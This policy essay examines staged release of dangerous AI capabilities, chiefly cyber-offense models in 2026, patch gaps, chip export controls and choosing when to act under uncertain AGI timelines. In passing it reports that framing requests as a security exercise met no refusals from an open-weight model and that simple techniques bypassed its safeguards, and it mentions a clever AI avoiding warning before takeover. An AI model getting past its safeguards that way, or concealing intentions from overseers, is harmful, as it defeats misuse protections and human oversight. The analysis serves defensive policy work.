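A developer can give a dangerous capability to defenders first and to everyone else later, rather than publishing it at once or keeping it secret. Whether this works depends on how long the capability takes to spread and what defenders can finish in the meantime. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), called that interval the "adaptation buffer".

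Toner, a former OpenAI board member, begins with the falling cost of copying a capability. As that cost falls, a law covering every model above a fixed level of ability applies to more people each year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium to build. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

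But falling costs also make the spread of a capability fairly predictable. Once a frontier model can do something dangerous, defenders know that criminals will probably be able to do it soon. In the meantime they can repair software, teach power companies about the new attacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment, and many of these measures don't involve AI.

Toner starts the buffer when people can clearly see a capability coming, which may be before any model has it. There are therefore two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay the end by keeping their newest models private for a while, and evaluators can bring forward the start by testing how close models are to a dangerous ability. If w is the warning time before the capability first appears and L is the time it then takes to become widely available, a defence is ready only if

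s + D < w + L

where D is the defence's lead time (how long it takes from its start until it has its effect) and s is the time people lose before starting.

### The five months after Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that the software industry would have time to prepare (Willison, 7 April 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

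On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to 12 months.

The first open-weight rival came sooner. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks while giving selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That schedule puts the weights' release at about 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement and less than three months after its forecast.

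GLM-5.3 may not have fully caught up. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, nearly level with Mythos Preview's 56. But Epoch AI places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. Six to seven months before August, Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview, so the full buffer may be somewhat longer than 143 days.

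### What defenders could finish in time

Defenders found flaws quickly. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

Repairs took longer. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By 22 May it had reported about 530 serious bugs to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed bugs, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. On average, a serious bug took two weeks to fix.

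Users then have to install the fix. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites Verizon data showing that the median company took 43 days to patch critical bugs in 2025, up from 32 the year before. If maintainers took two weeks to produce a fix, the total would be 57 days, so the median company could have patched any bug that Anthropic reported by 2 July before GLM-5.3's weights came out. If maintainers took the full 90 days allowed by the industry's disclosure convention, the total would be 133 days, and the median company could have patched in time only bugs reported by 17 April. Half of companies would have needed longer in either case.

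| Defence | Lead time | Against a buffer of 143 days |
|---|---|---|
| An average fix, then installation at the median company | 57 days | Fits |
| A fix that takes the full 90 days, then installation | 133 days | Barely fits |
| A vaccine against a new virus, at the record pace of COVID-19 | About 11 months from genetic sequence to first authorisation | Too slow |
| A universal flu vaccine | Decades of research so far | Far too slow |

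Biology therefore needs a much earlier start. Even the COVID-19 vaccines, which drew on many years of earlier research, took most of 2020 to develop, and manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses. Stockpiling masks or tightening checks on DNA orders is faster, but if a defence takes years, work on it has to begin before any model has the capability. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI's tests suggested its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. Based on how far open-weight models have trailed the leading models since then, they have had time to reach that level, while there is still no universal flu vaccine.

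In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws Glasswing found had patches, and that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. AISI's tests are evidence against this, since Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had observed. His complaint about secrecy is stronger, although publishing details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers.

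The number of patches in May was low partly because most of the 90-day periods had not run out. Epoch AI (2026) found that notable organisations published about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Organisations usually publish a vulnerability once they have a fix, so repairs had probably sped up considerably.

It is hard to tell how much harm this prevented. Blanco cites Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, as observing that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it. This is only weak evidence that the defences held, because victims rarely learn which model an attacker used and investigations can take months.

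### When a fix reveals the flaw

Repairing software during the buffer doesn't end the problem, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. With open-source software, anyone can read the repaired code, often before users receive the update. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap. Until recently, few attackers had the skill to exploit it.

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could do so (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each of six recent Firefox versions came out, and it produced a working attack on every version. Each took up to 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The model had to combine several flaws, and its attacks on the newest versions also needed an unpublished one.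 The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

The $1,000 figure understates the experiment's cost. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment. A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack, and they make no claim about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. Still, the result shows how quickly this skill spread. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches, and about four months later a model that anyone can download was doing comparable work.

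Once attackers have this ability, defenders will have only days to get each new fix to users. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly. Suppose developers publish fixes at random times during the week and ship them in the next update. An attacker who needs two days to build a working attack would then have one before the update for about 71% of fixes. An attacker who needs 12 hours would have one for about 93%. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship and to release them faster. The months of buffer are therefore needed both to clear old bugs and to change how companies publish and install updates, which will matter long after the buffer ends.

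### Limiting access or building resilience

People who accept that AI misuse is dangerous disagree about whether to focus on keeping dangerous capabilities scarce. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a nonproliferation strategy that would track advanced chips, lock down model weights and build safeguards into models. Toner wants to use some of these measures to delay the spread of a capability, and she doesn't reject the others. But she objects to making permanent scarcity the goal, because enforcement would have to become more invasive each year while achieving less.

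*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more systematic account of the alternative. It traces harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Most policy for advanced AI acts on the first two steps, while adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three.

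| Type of adaptation | What it does | Example for an attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes dangerous use harder or costlier | Agreements between countries to prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Stops the attempt from succeeding | AI tools that protect networks |
| Remedy | Limits the damage after a success | Spare equipment and plans for rapid repair |

The effects of the three types multiply. If a country halves the number of attempts, the share that succeed, and the damage from each success, the expected damage falls to an eighth. That would be excellent for ordinary hacking but less reassuring for an engineered pandemic, where an eighth of the expected damage could still mean an enormous number of deaths.

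Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out a related programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, short for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential acceleration. He wants people to speed up the technologies that protect more than they threaten, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools for checking information. Clean air helps against any airborne virus, whoever made it, without anyone having to decide who may use AI. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he also suggested that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to gain time to prepare.

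Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position for different reasons. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warn that if a government relies on scarcity and open models keep catching up, it will have to restrict open weights, then access to closed models, and eventually what researchers may publish. They call a measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Resilience, by contrast, needs legislatures, agencies, hospitals and schools to work together over years. A government that is bad at this will find it easier to give orders to a few AI companies, so they expect neglect of resilience to lead to harsher controls.

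Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is automated bug-finding. For years, free tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because those tools mostly find flaws, whereas Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 can also turn them into finished attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for the slow organisational changes that delay everyone else's use of AI.

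The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor think that testing models before release, done well, could give defenders more time, and Toner notes that many supporters of nonproliferation want a delay of only a year or two. The remaining question is how much effort should go into securing the delay and how much into using it to repair defences. Restricting access for a few months achieves almost nothing if defenders make no repairs in that time, and a repair that takes five months comes too late if attackers get the capability in three.

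### How companies staged their releases in 2026

Anthropic now sells two versions of a model, which its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but when its safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model usually answers instead. Organisations doing defensive security or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, so customers give up some privacy in return for the wider access.

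This arrangement grew out of the restricted preview. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, the first public model of the Mythos class, along with Mythos 5 for approved users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Just one week before the release, on 2 June, Anthropic had still written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built strong enough safeguards. A company that sets its own standard can decide within a week that it has met that standard, and competition gives it a reason to do so.

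According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and then released them to everyone, while OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models for as long as they offer them. Two weeks is about the time it takes to write one fix, and much less than most companies need to install it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed the published model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues independently met no refusals when they told GLM-5.3 that its attacks were a security exercise.

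Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing the weights. Even so, Ament and colleagues noted a few days before the weights came out that early benchmark data suggested the model might be better than GLM-5.3 at attacks like those on Firefox. Restoring a missing skill is harder for users than removing refusals, but hacking also draws on general programming ability, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

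In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and colleagues propose replacing each company's private judgement about releasing open weights with common rules. Stronger models would have to meet stricter conditions before release, and some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. Their example of the present system is OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before releasing it in 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to behave maliciously and concluded that the copy wasn't substantially more dangerous than models already available. If every developer uses that test, each release raises the level of danger allowed in the next, and a series of small increases can pass any fixed limit.

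Even if a developer gives weights only to verified users, a single leak still makes them public. Bernardi and colleagues recall that Meta's first Llama model leaked online a week after researchers could request it. If 200 organisations each had a 1% chance of leaking a model in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87%. Developers can avoid handing out so many copies by selling access from their own servers, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

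### Who counts as a trusted user

Staged release requires someone to choose which defenders get access. Anthropic chose them in April, but the US government intervened in June. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, in or outside the country. To ensure it complied, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to DW, which adds that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the commerce secretary said that the government had worked with Anthropic to align the model with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

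The order fits Narayanan and Kapoor's description of an extraordinary measure. It also interrupted defensive work, since a German hospital using Mythos 5 to find flaws in its systems would have lost access overnight. A staged release depends on the developer's ability to withdraw access, and a government can use that ability for other ends.

Z.ai used the launch of GLM-5.3 to attack restricted access. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not just a few closed-model companies, Baptista and Chen report for Reuters. Z.ai has a product to promote, but Anthropic partly agrees. Anthropic has written that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By June it had approved about 200 of them, or at most 0.2%.

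Outsiders still gain a lot when organisations with early access repair software that everyone uses. Every Firefox user benefits from Mozilla's 271 fixes without using Mythos. But a school with badly configured servers, or a water company running custom software, has to find its own security flaws. Staged release helps these organisations least, and many of them have no security staff who could use the model if they got it.

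### Whether the buffer will last

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), Scott Alexander is fairly relaxed about open models because he expects the best closed models to stay about six months ahead. If the closed models are aligned, they could use that time to warn people about a dangerous open model, prepare for it and work out a strategy. Even after that, he expects defenders to have the advantage. The argument doesn't show that the closed models will be aligned, and Alexander says that nobody currently knows how to align AI.

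Alexander argues that societies hate preparing for disasters but react strongly to the first one, and he relies on that reaction to limit misuse by criminals. He expects hackers with open models to do billions of dollars of damage, after which governments will panic and ban such models. He also expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would bring a ban before a huge one was possible. He would therefore put political effort into the danger of an AI takeover rather than into banning open weights in advance, because a clever AI would try not to give any warning.

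Alexander's own strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast. There might be no attacks at all between the small increase in danger and the large one. On average, if terrorists attempted one attack every two years and AI passed through the intermediate stage in six months, about 0.25 attempts would fall in that stage, and the chance of none would be about 78%. (This treats attempts as independent, and AI could make them more frequent, as Alexander expects.)

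If AI progress speeds up and open models stay the same number of months behind, defenders with frontier access will have a larger lead in capability, which helps wherever AI does the defensive work. Several Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write fixes. But people still approve and install most updates, and factories still have to make vaccines, so many lead times won't shrink as quickly. Dangerous capabilities could also overlap. If the buffer is five months and one new danger appears each year, defenders usually deal with one at most, but if one appears every two months, they face two or three at a time. Toner doesn't "particularly like our chances" in that situation.

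A buffer can also end without warning. Toner points out that a new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving defenders no time to prepare. The panic ban that Alexander expects could stop developers from publishing stronger models, but attackers would keep the copies they already had, and hospitals and power companies would still have to make the repairs they had put off.

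## Timelines and the control of chips and AI technology between states

Neither governments nor developers can recall a published model, but governments can stop a shipment of chips. The United States has restricted China's supply of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Whether this helps the United States depends heavily on when AGI arrives. Chip controls leave a rival short of computing power within a year or two. Over a longer period, they also give the rival a reason to make its own chips, and the seller loses customers. The shortage may decide which country leads if AGI arrives while the rival is still short of chips, but the rival's own chips and the lost sales may matter more if AGI arrives much later.

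### The same control with AGI in 2028 and in 2040

A rough calculation shows how much the date matters. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the United States and China, cites an analysis of chipmakers' plans. It found that Huawei, the Chinese maker of Ascend AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's then doubles every d years, growing fiftyfold from 2% to draw level will take d × log2(50), or about 5.6d years.

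| | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's relative output, doubling every year after 2027 | 4% | Level with Nvidia since about 2033 |
| Huawei's relative output, doubling every two years | About 3% | Level with Nvidia since about 2038 |
| Sales to China lost, counting from 2026 | Two years' worth | 14 years' worth |
| China's position when AGI arrives | Short of chips | Self-sufficient, and selling chips to others |

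Neither growth rate is a forecast. Huawei's relative output is currently falling, and if it stayed at 2%, the chip controls would still work in 2040. A distant AGI date therefore weakens the case for them only if China can eventually make good chips in large numbers. That depends mostly on chipmaking machines, which the United States and its allies also restrict. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 could consistently support selling China chips, to reduce its reason to make its own, while denying it the machines to make them.

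It is also unclear how much the controls drive China's effort to make its own chips. Anthropic notes that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls began. Chinese cities now compete to subsidise AI developers, for example with vouchers for computing power, and Lawfare says American export controls can't affect those incentives. When Washington offered to sell China better chips, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that China was "rejecting" them (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). If so, China probably wants its own chip industry with or without the controls. The controls may therefore do less to encourage Chinese substitutes than their opponents think, and lifting them might recover fewer sales.

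### Dario Amodei's case for export controls

The best-known argument for chip controls assumes a very early date for AGI. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things in 2026 or 2027. He expected it to take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to build, and thought American companies would certainly have the chips. If China had them too, he argued, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have such AI. Their lead might be temporary, but they could make it last by using AI to help build better AI.

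Amodei accepted that training a given model gets cheaper every year, but expected companies to keep spending more, so the frontier would still require enormous numbers of chips. He doubted that smugglers could supply that many. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap models had prompted the essay, reportedly had 50,000 chips worth about $1 billion. At that price, a million chips would cost $20 billion, and Amodei thought it hard to hide even $10 billion of trade.

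His dates have since moved back by about a year. In January 2026 he wrote that "powerful AI" could arrive within one to two years (Fortune, 2026), and in May Anthropic wrote that it expected transformative AI by 2028. Anthropic believes that tighter controls and a crackdown on Chinese companies that distil American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

That would be much longer than today's lead. After four years of controls, the best Chinese open models trail by three to ten months, depending on the test. Anthropic blames loopholes for the small gap, and argues that better algorithms can't replace chips because researchers need chips to discover them. But Moonshot matched Grok 4 with an estimated 1/86 of the computing power, so Chinese developers can evidently do a lot with few chips. If they can keep doing so until 2028, the controls will produce a smaller lead than Anthropic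 hopes.

The value of a lead also depends on the speed of takeoff. With the two-month takeoff that *AI 2040* assumes by default, a six-month lead could be decisive, and a two-year lead would be little better. If takeoff lasts a decade, even a two-year lead may not be decisive.

Amodei had long warned about the dangers of an AI race, and ChinaTalk asked how that fits with trying to win one. He answered that the positions aren't really opposed, because he worries most about an evenly matched race. Anthropic's paper argues for a clear national lead much as Bostrom argued for a clear lead by one developer. Its argument has the same weakness, since the leader might use the time its lead provides to get further ahead. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back.

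### Mutual sabotage

Rivals might try to stop a country from building such a lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that aggressively tries to dominate AI alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the project through covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. They think the AI superpowers are already in this position because sabotage is relatively easy. They propose combining deterrence with the nonproliferation strategy that Toner criticised, and using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. They give no specific date for the strategy, referring only to "the years ahead".

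If they are right, chip controls can't safely bring about the world Amodei hopes for, in which only the United States and its allies have such AI. The controls could even make sabotage more likely, since a country that expects to fall behind for good has more reason to attack than one that expects to catch up.

But deterrence works only if the rival notices the project in time. If AGI arrived in 2028 after a two-month takeoff, a government would have perhaps weeks to work out what a foreign company was doing and decide whether to act. If AGI arrived in 2040, states could agree in advance on which projects count as a bid for dominance and how to inspect them, though they could also use those years to hide or fortify their data centres. In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks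 tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The channel might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not establish when sabotage is justified.

### Leading by having the world use American technology

Another view is that a country leads when everyone else builds on its technology. According to Phenomenal World (2025), as recently as March 2025 no major American technology company dared to suggest selling China the best American AI hardware. By December, President Trump had announced that he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the company's best. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, put this into effect, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said the policy would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

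Sales help pay for the next generation of chips, and engineers who learn to program Nvidia's chips tend to keep buying them. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 extends this reasoning to the rest of the world, calling for exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications to allies. It also supports American open-weight models, on the grounds that they could become global standards in some areas of business and research.

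Supporters of this approach seldom give a date for AGI, but their argument works best if AGI is distant. A country's engineers, companies and ministries take years to come to depend on one supplier. If AGI arrives in 2028, two more years of H200 sales would create little dependence, but China would have the chips to train and run its models at the critical time.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues that policymakers put too much weight on denying other countries chips. It compares AI to malware rather than uranium, because AI is hard to contain and easy to adapt. It recommends focusing on how people access and misuse deployed systems, and encouraging open-source tools for defence. The malware comparison fits the spread of existing capabilities well, but it doesn't address Amodei's concern about which country gets a new capability first.

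Exporting to allies and exporting to China are also separate decisions. Anthropic wants the world to use American AI too, and opposes only the sales to China. The United States can promote its chips in Brazil whether it expects AGI in 2028 or 2040, so the expected date mainly affects what it should sell to China.

### American rules in December 2026

American policy combines both views and has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. It relaxed limits on some chip sales to China in January 2026, then restricted remote access to chips in November and formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access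 and Advanced IC* (2026) notes that the withdrawal also removed the special export category for model weights.

| Transaction | Current American rule |
|---|---|
| H200-class or weaker chips, from the United States to users in China | Licence, decided case by case if the seller meets certain conditions |
| More powerful chips to China | Licence, with a presumption of refusal |
| Advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries | Licence, with a presumption of refusal |
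| Advanced chips for a data centre anywhere that rents out significant computing power to Chinese companies | Licence, decided case by case |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, except for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips bound for China and bars sales that would delay American orders. It also caps shipments of a chip to China at half the number shipped to American customers. If Americans had received a million H200s, China could receive 500,000, ten times DeepSeek's reported stock. That is fewer than the millions Amodei thinks AGI requires, but it would considerably ease China's shortage. Amodei compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons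 to North Korea, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes a different route, by which a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia instead of smuggling them. The rule applies above a total processing performance of 12 million, which equals about 570 chips at the upper limit of the January rule. This threshold is low compared with the 50,000 chips DeepSeek reportedly had. But the rule adds up computing power only within one data centre or across linked ones, so a company could still rent smaller amounts in many unconnected data centres. That would be awkward for a large training run but adequate for running finished models.

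The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the treasury secretary said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If AGI is two years away, a one-year delay in enforcement takes up half the time in which the control could matter.

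### China's draft controls and its open models

China is also considering limits on foreign access to its AI. In July its officials discussed restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, and making it a national security offence to leak proprietary AI technology, according to RANE (2026). The draft rules that followed on 16 October were much milder. They would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

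The strictest parts of China's proposed export controls are narrow. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from Chinese state media, says the proposed bans include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or core government work. The commerce ministry described the revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

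The draft suggests that Beijing wants Chinese open models to keep spreading but also wants the power to stop a particular release. The exemption lets published weights keep circulating, but simplified licensing implies that some future releases would need permission. The proposal did not immediately end open releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft appeared, before the final rules were in force.

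China's approach to open models is not a reliable guide to when Beijing expects AGI. A government expecting AGI in 2028 would have good reason to close its best models soon, while one expecting it in 2040 would have more reason to offer free models to win foreign users. But China is behind, and a lagging country may favour openness in either case because it has less to give away. Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories already seem to be keeping their best models proprietary, which they could do for commercial reasons without any order from the state.

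### Countries without a frontier laboratory

Most countries can't build a frontier laboratory or a chip industry by 2028. If AGI arrives that early, they will depend on whatever access American and Chinese suppliers allow. After the June order that led Anthropic to shut off its best models, foreign hospitals and ministries can't count on paid access. Downloaded open models would keep working, but they would be months behind the best models, and that gap might matter a great deal by then.

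These countries might also get little of the income from AGI. An American public fund would presumably pay Americans. A country that earns much of its income from call centres or outsourced programming could lose that work to AI systems whose owners pay tax elsewhere.

Hosting data centres gives a country some income and bargaining power, but not necessarily any AI of its own. The chips in a Malaysian data centre serve whoever rents them. The November rule makes local ownership harder. A Brazilian company needs a licence to import advanced chips into Brazil, while an American company building a data centre there can avoid needing one by meeting reporting requirements. This encourages Brazilians to rent computing power from American companies instead of owning it. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

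If AGI arrives in 2040, countries without a laboratory would have much better prospects. Owners would have replaced today's chips several times by then, but power stations, trained engineers and experience with AI would still be useful. Hospitals and farms could gain a lot from models well behind the frontier. China's substitutes for American technology, which Washington sees as a drawback of the controls, would give Brazil or Indonesia a second supplier. That should lower prices and reduce the damage if either the United States or China cut them off. They would lose much of that benefit if the two powers made customers choose between them.

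A few countries without leading AI laboratories have more influence now than they may have later. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Japan also makes important chipmaking equipment. The Associated Press reports that a proposal before the US Senate would compel both countries to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If AGI arrives in 2028, their export decisions could affect which country leads. By 2040, China may be making its own machines, and the Netherlands and Japan would then have lost a large customer and most of their influence.

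## Choosing when the date is unknown

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, but governments and developers still have to decide who gets frontier AI before it does. Most of these decisions can be made without knowing the exact date, because they depend on how likely AGI is to arrive before a measure takes effect and how bad it would be to act too early or too late.

### The chance that a measure comes too late

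Let F(t) be the probability that AGI has arrived by date t. A measure that people begin at date s, with a lead time of L, takes effect at s + L. The probability that it comes too late is therefore

F(s + L)

A measure such as a treaty with inspections might take five years to complete. If it does, work that begins now, in December 2026, would finish in December 2031, and a two-year delay in starting would push that to December 2033.

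| Forecast | Too late if begun now | Too late if begun in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2026 | About 40% | About 50% |
| LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | Under 20% | Under 20% |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Probably more than half | Higher still |

The first row uses the Metaculus forecasts reported by 80,000 Hours, with the 2031 figure linearly interpolated between those for 2029 and 2033. The second uses the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The third assumes, as the AI Futures Project does, that nobody deliberately slows development. Its forecasters give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The three groups define AGI differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

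Under Metaculus's forecast, a two-year delay adds about ten percentage points to the risk. If the LEAP experts' 20% is spread evenly over the years to 2039, the same delay adds only about three.

A planner who puts the decision off may never notice the harm done by waiting. Suppose the Metaculus forecast puts a 20% chance on AGI arriving before December 2028, and the planner reaches that month without it. The chance that a five-year measure begun then will be late is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 38%. That figure leaves out the cases in which AGI arrived during the wait. Because it is almost the same as today's figure, the delay seems to have done no harm, and the same reasoning could then justify another two-year delay.

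The calculation also gives a late measure no value, which is often too harsh. Checks on DNA orders would still be useful after AGI, although a law meant to stop a company from seizing power would not be useful if the company had already done so.

### When delay costs most

A simple model shows how the cost of delay changes with the timeline. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year that it hasn't yet arrived, and let m be the median number of years until it does. The chance that AGI is still absent after t years is 2^(−t/m). Delaying a measure by two years therefore raises the chance that it comes too late by

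2^(−L/m) − 2^(−(L+2)/m)

| Median time until AGI | Added risk for a five-year measure | Added risk for a six-month measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 points | 53 points |
| 2 years | 9 points | 42 points |
| 4 years | 12 points | 27 points |
| 10 years | 9 points | 13 points |
| 24 years | 5 points | 6 points |
| 50 years | 3 points | 3 points |

For the five-year measure, delay does the most harm when the median is about four years. If the median is 50 years, there will probably be time to start later. If it is one year, the measure has a 97% chance of being late even if work begins today, so hurrying gains very little. A short timeline is still urgent, but it favours measures that can be finished in months, such as halting large training runs or giving a legislature access to a company's best model, over trying to rush a treaty.

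Slow measures can still be worth starting when they have a good chance of being late. In his essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord works through the case of writing a book. He reckons that a book needs about five years to have an impact, including the time to find a publisher and for readers to act on it. Ord gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. (His median is 2038, and by "transformative AI" he means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress.)

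*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), a summary of an interview with Ord, argues that a five-year project might lose as much as half its expected value and still be the best choice, if it would otherwise achieve ten or 100 times as much as the alternatives. By the same arithmetic, a treaty with a 75% chance of being late is worth more than a quick measure if it would do ten times as much good, because a quarter of ten is 2.5. Ord thinks it is a mistake to choose the plan one would regret least. Someone who spends four years on a treaty and sees AGI arrive first will feel foolish, but may still have made the right choice given the evidence at the start.

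### A rule for publishing a model

Publishing a model's weights takes a day, but people need much longer to build businesses and institutions around the model. A developer deciding when to publish has to compare two risks. If it waits, perhaps until defenders have repaired more software, AGI may arrive before the release can do any good. If it publishes now, someone may use the model to cause a catastrophe that a later release would have avoided.

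Let p be the chance that waiting is too late, c the amount by which publishing in time lowers the chance of a harmful concentration of power, and C the cost of such a concentration. Let m now stand for the chance of catastrophic misuse that publishing now adds, compared with waiting, and M for the cost of that catastrophe. The developer should publish now if

p × c × C > m × M

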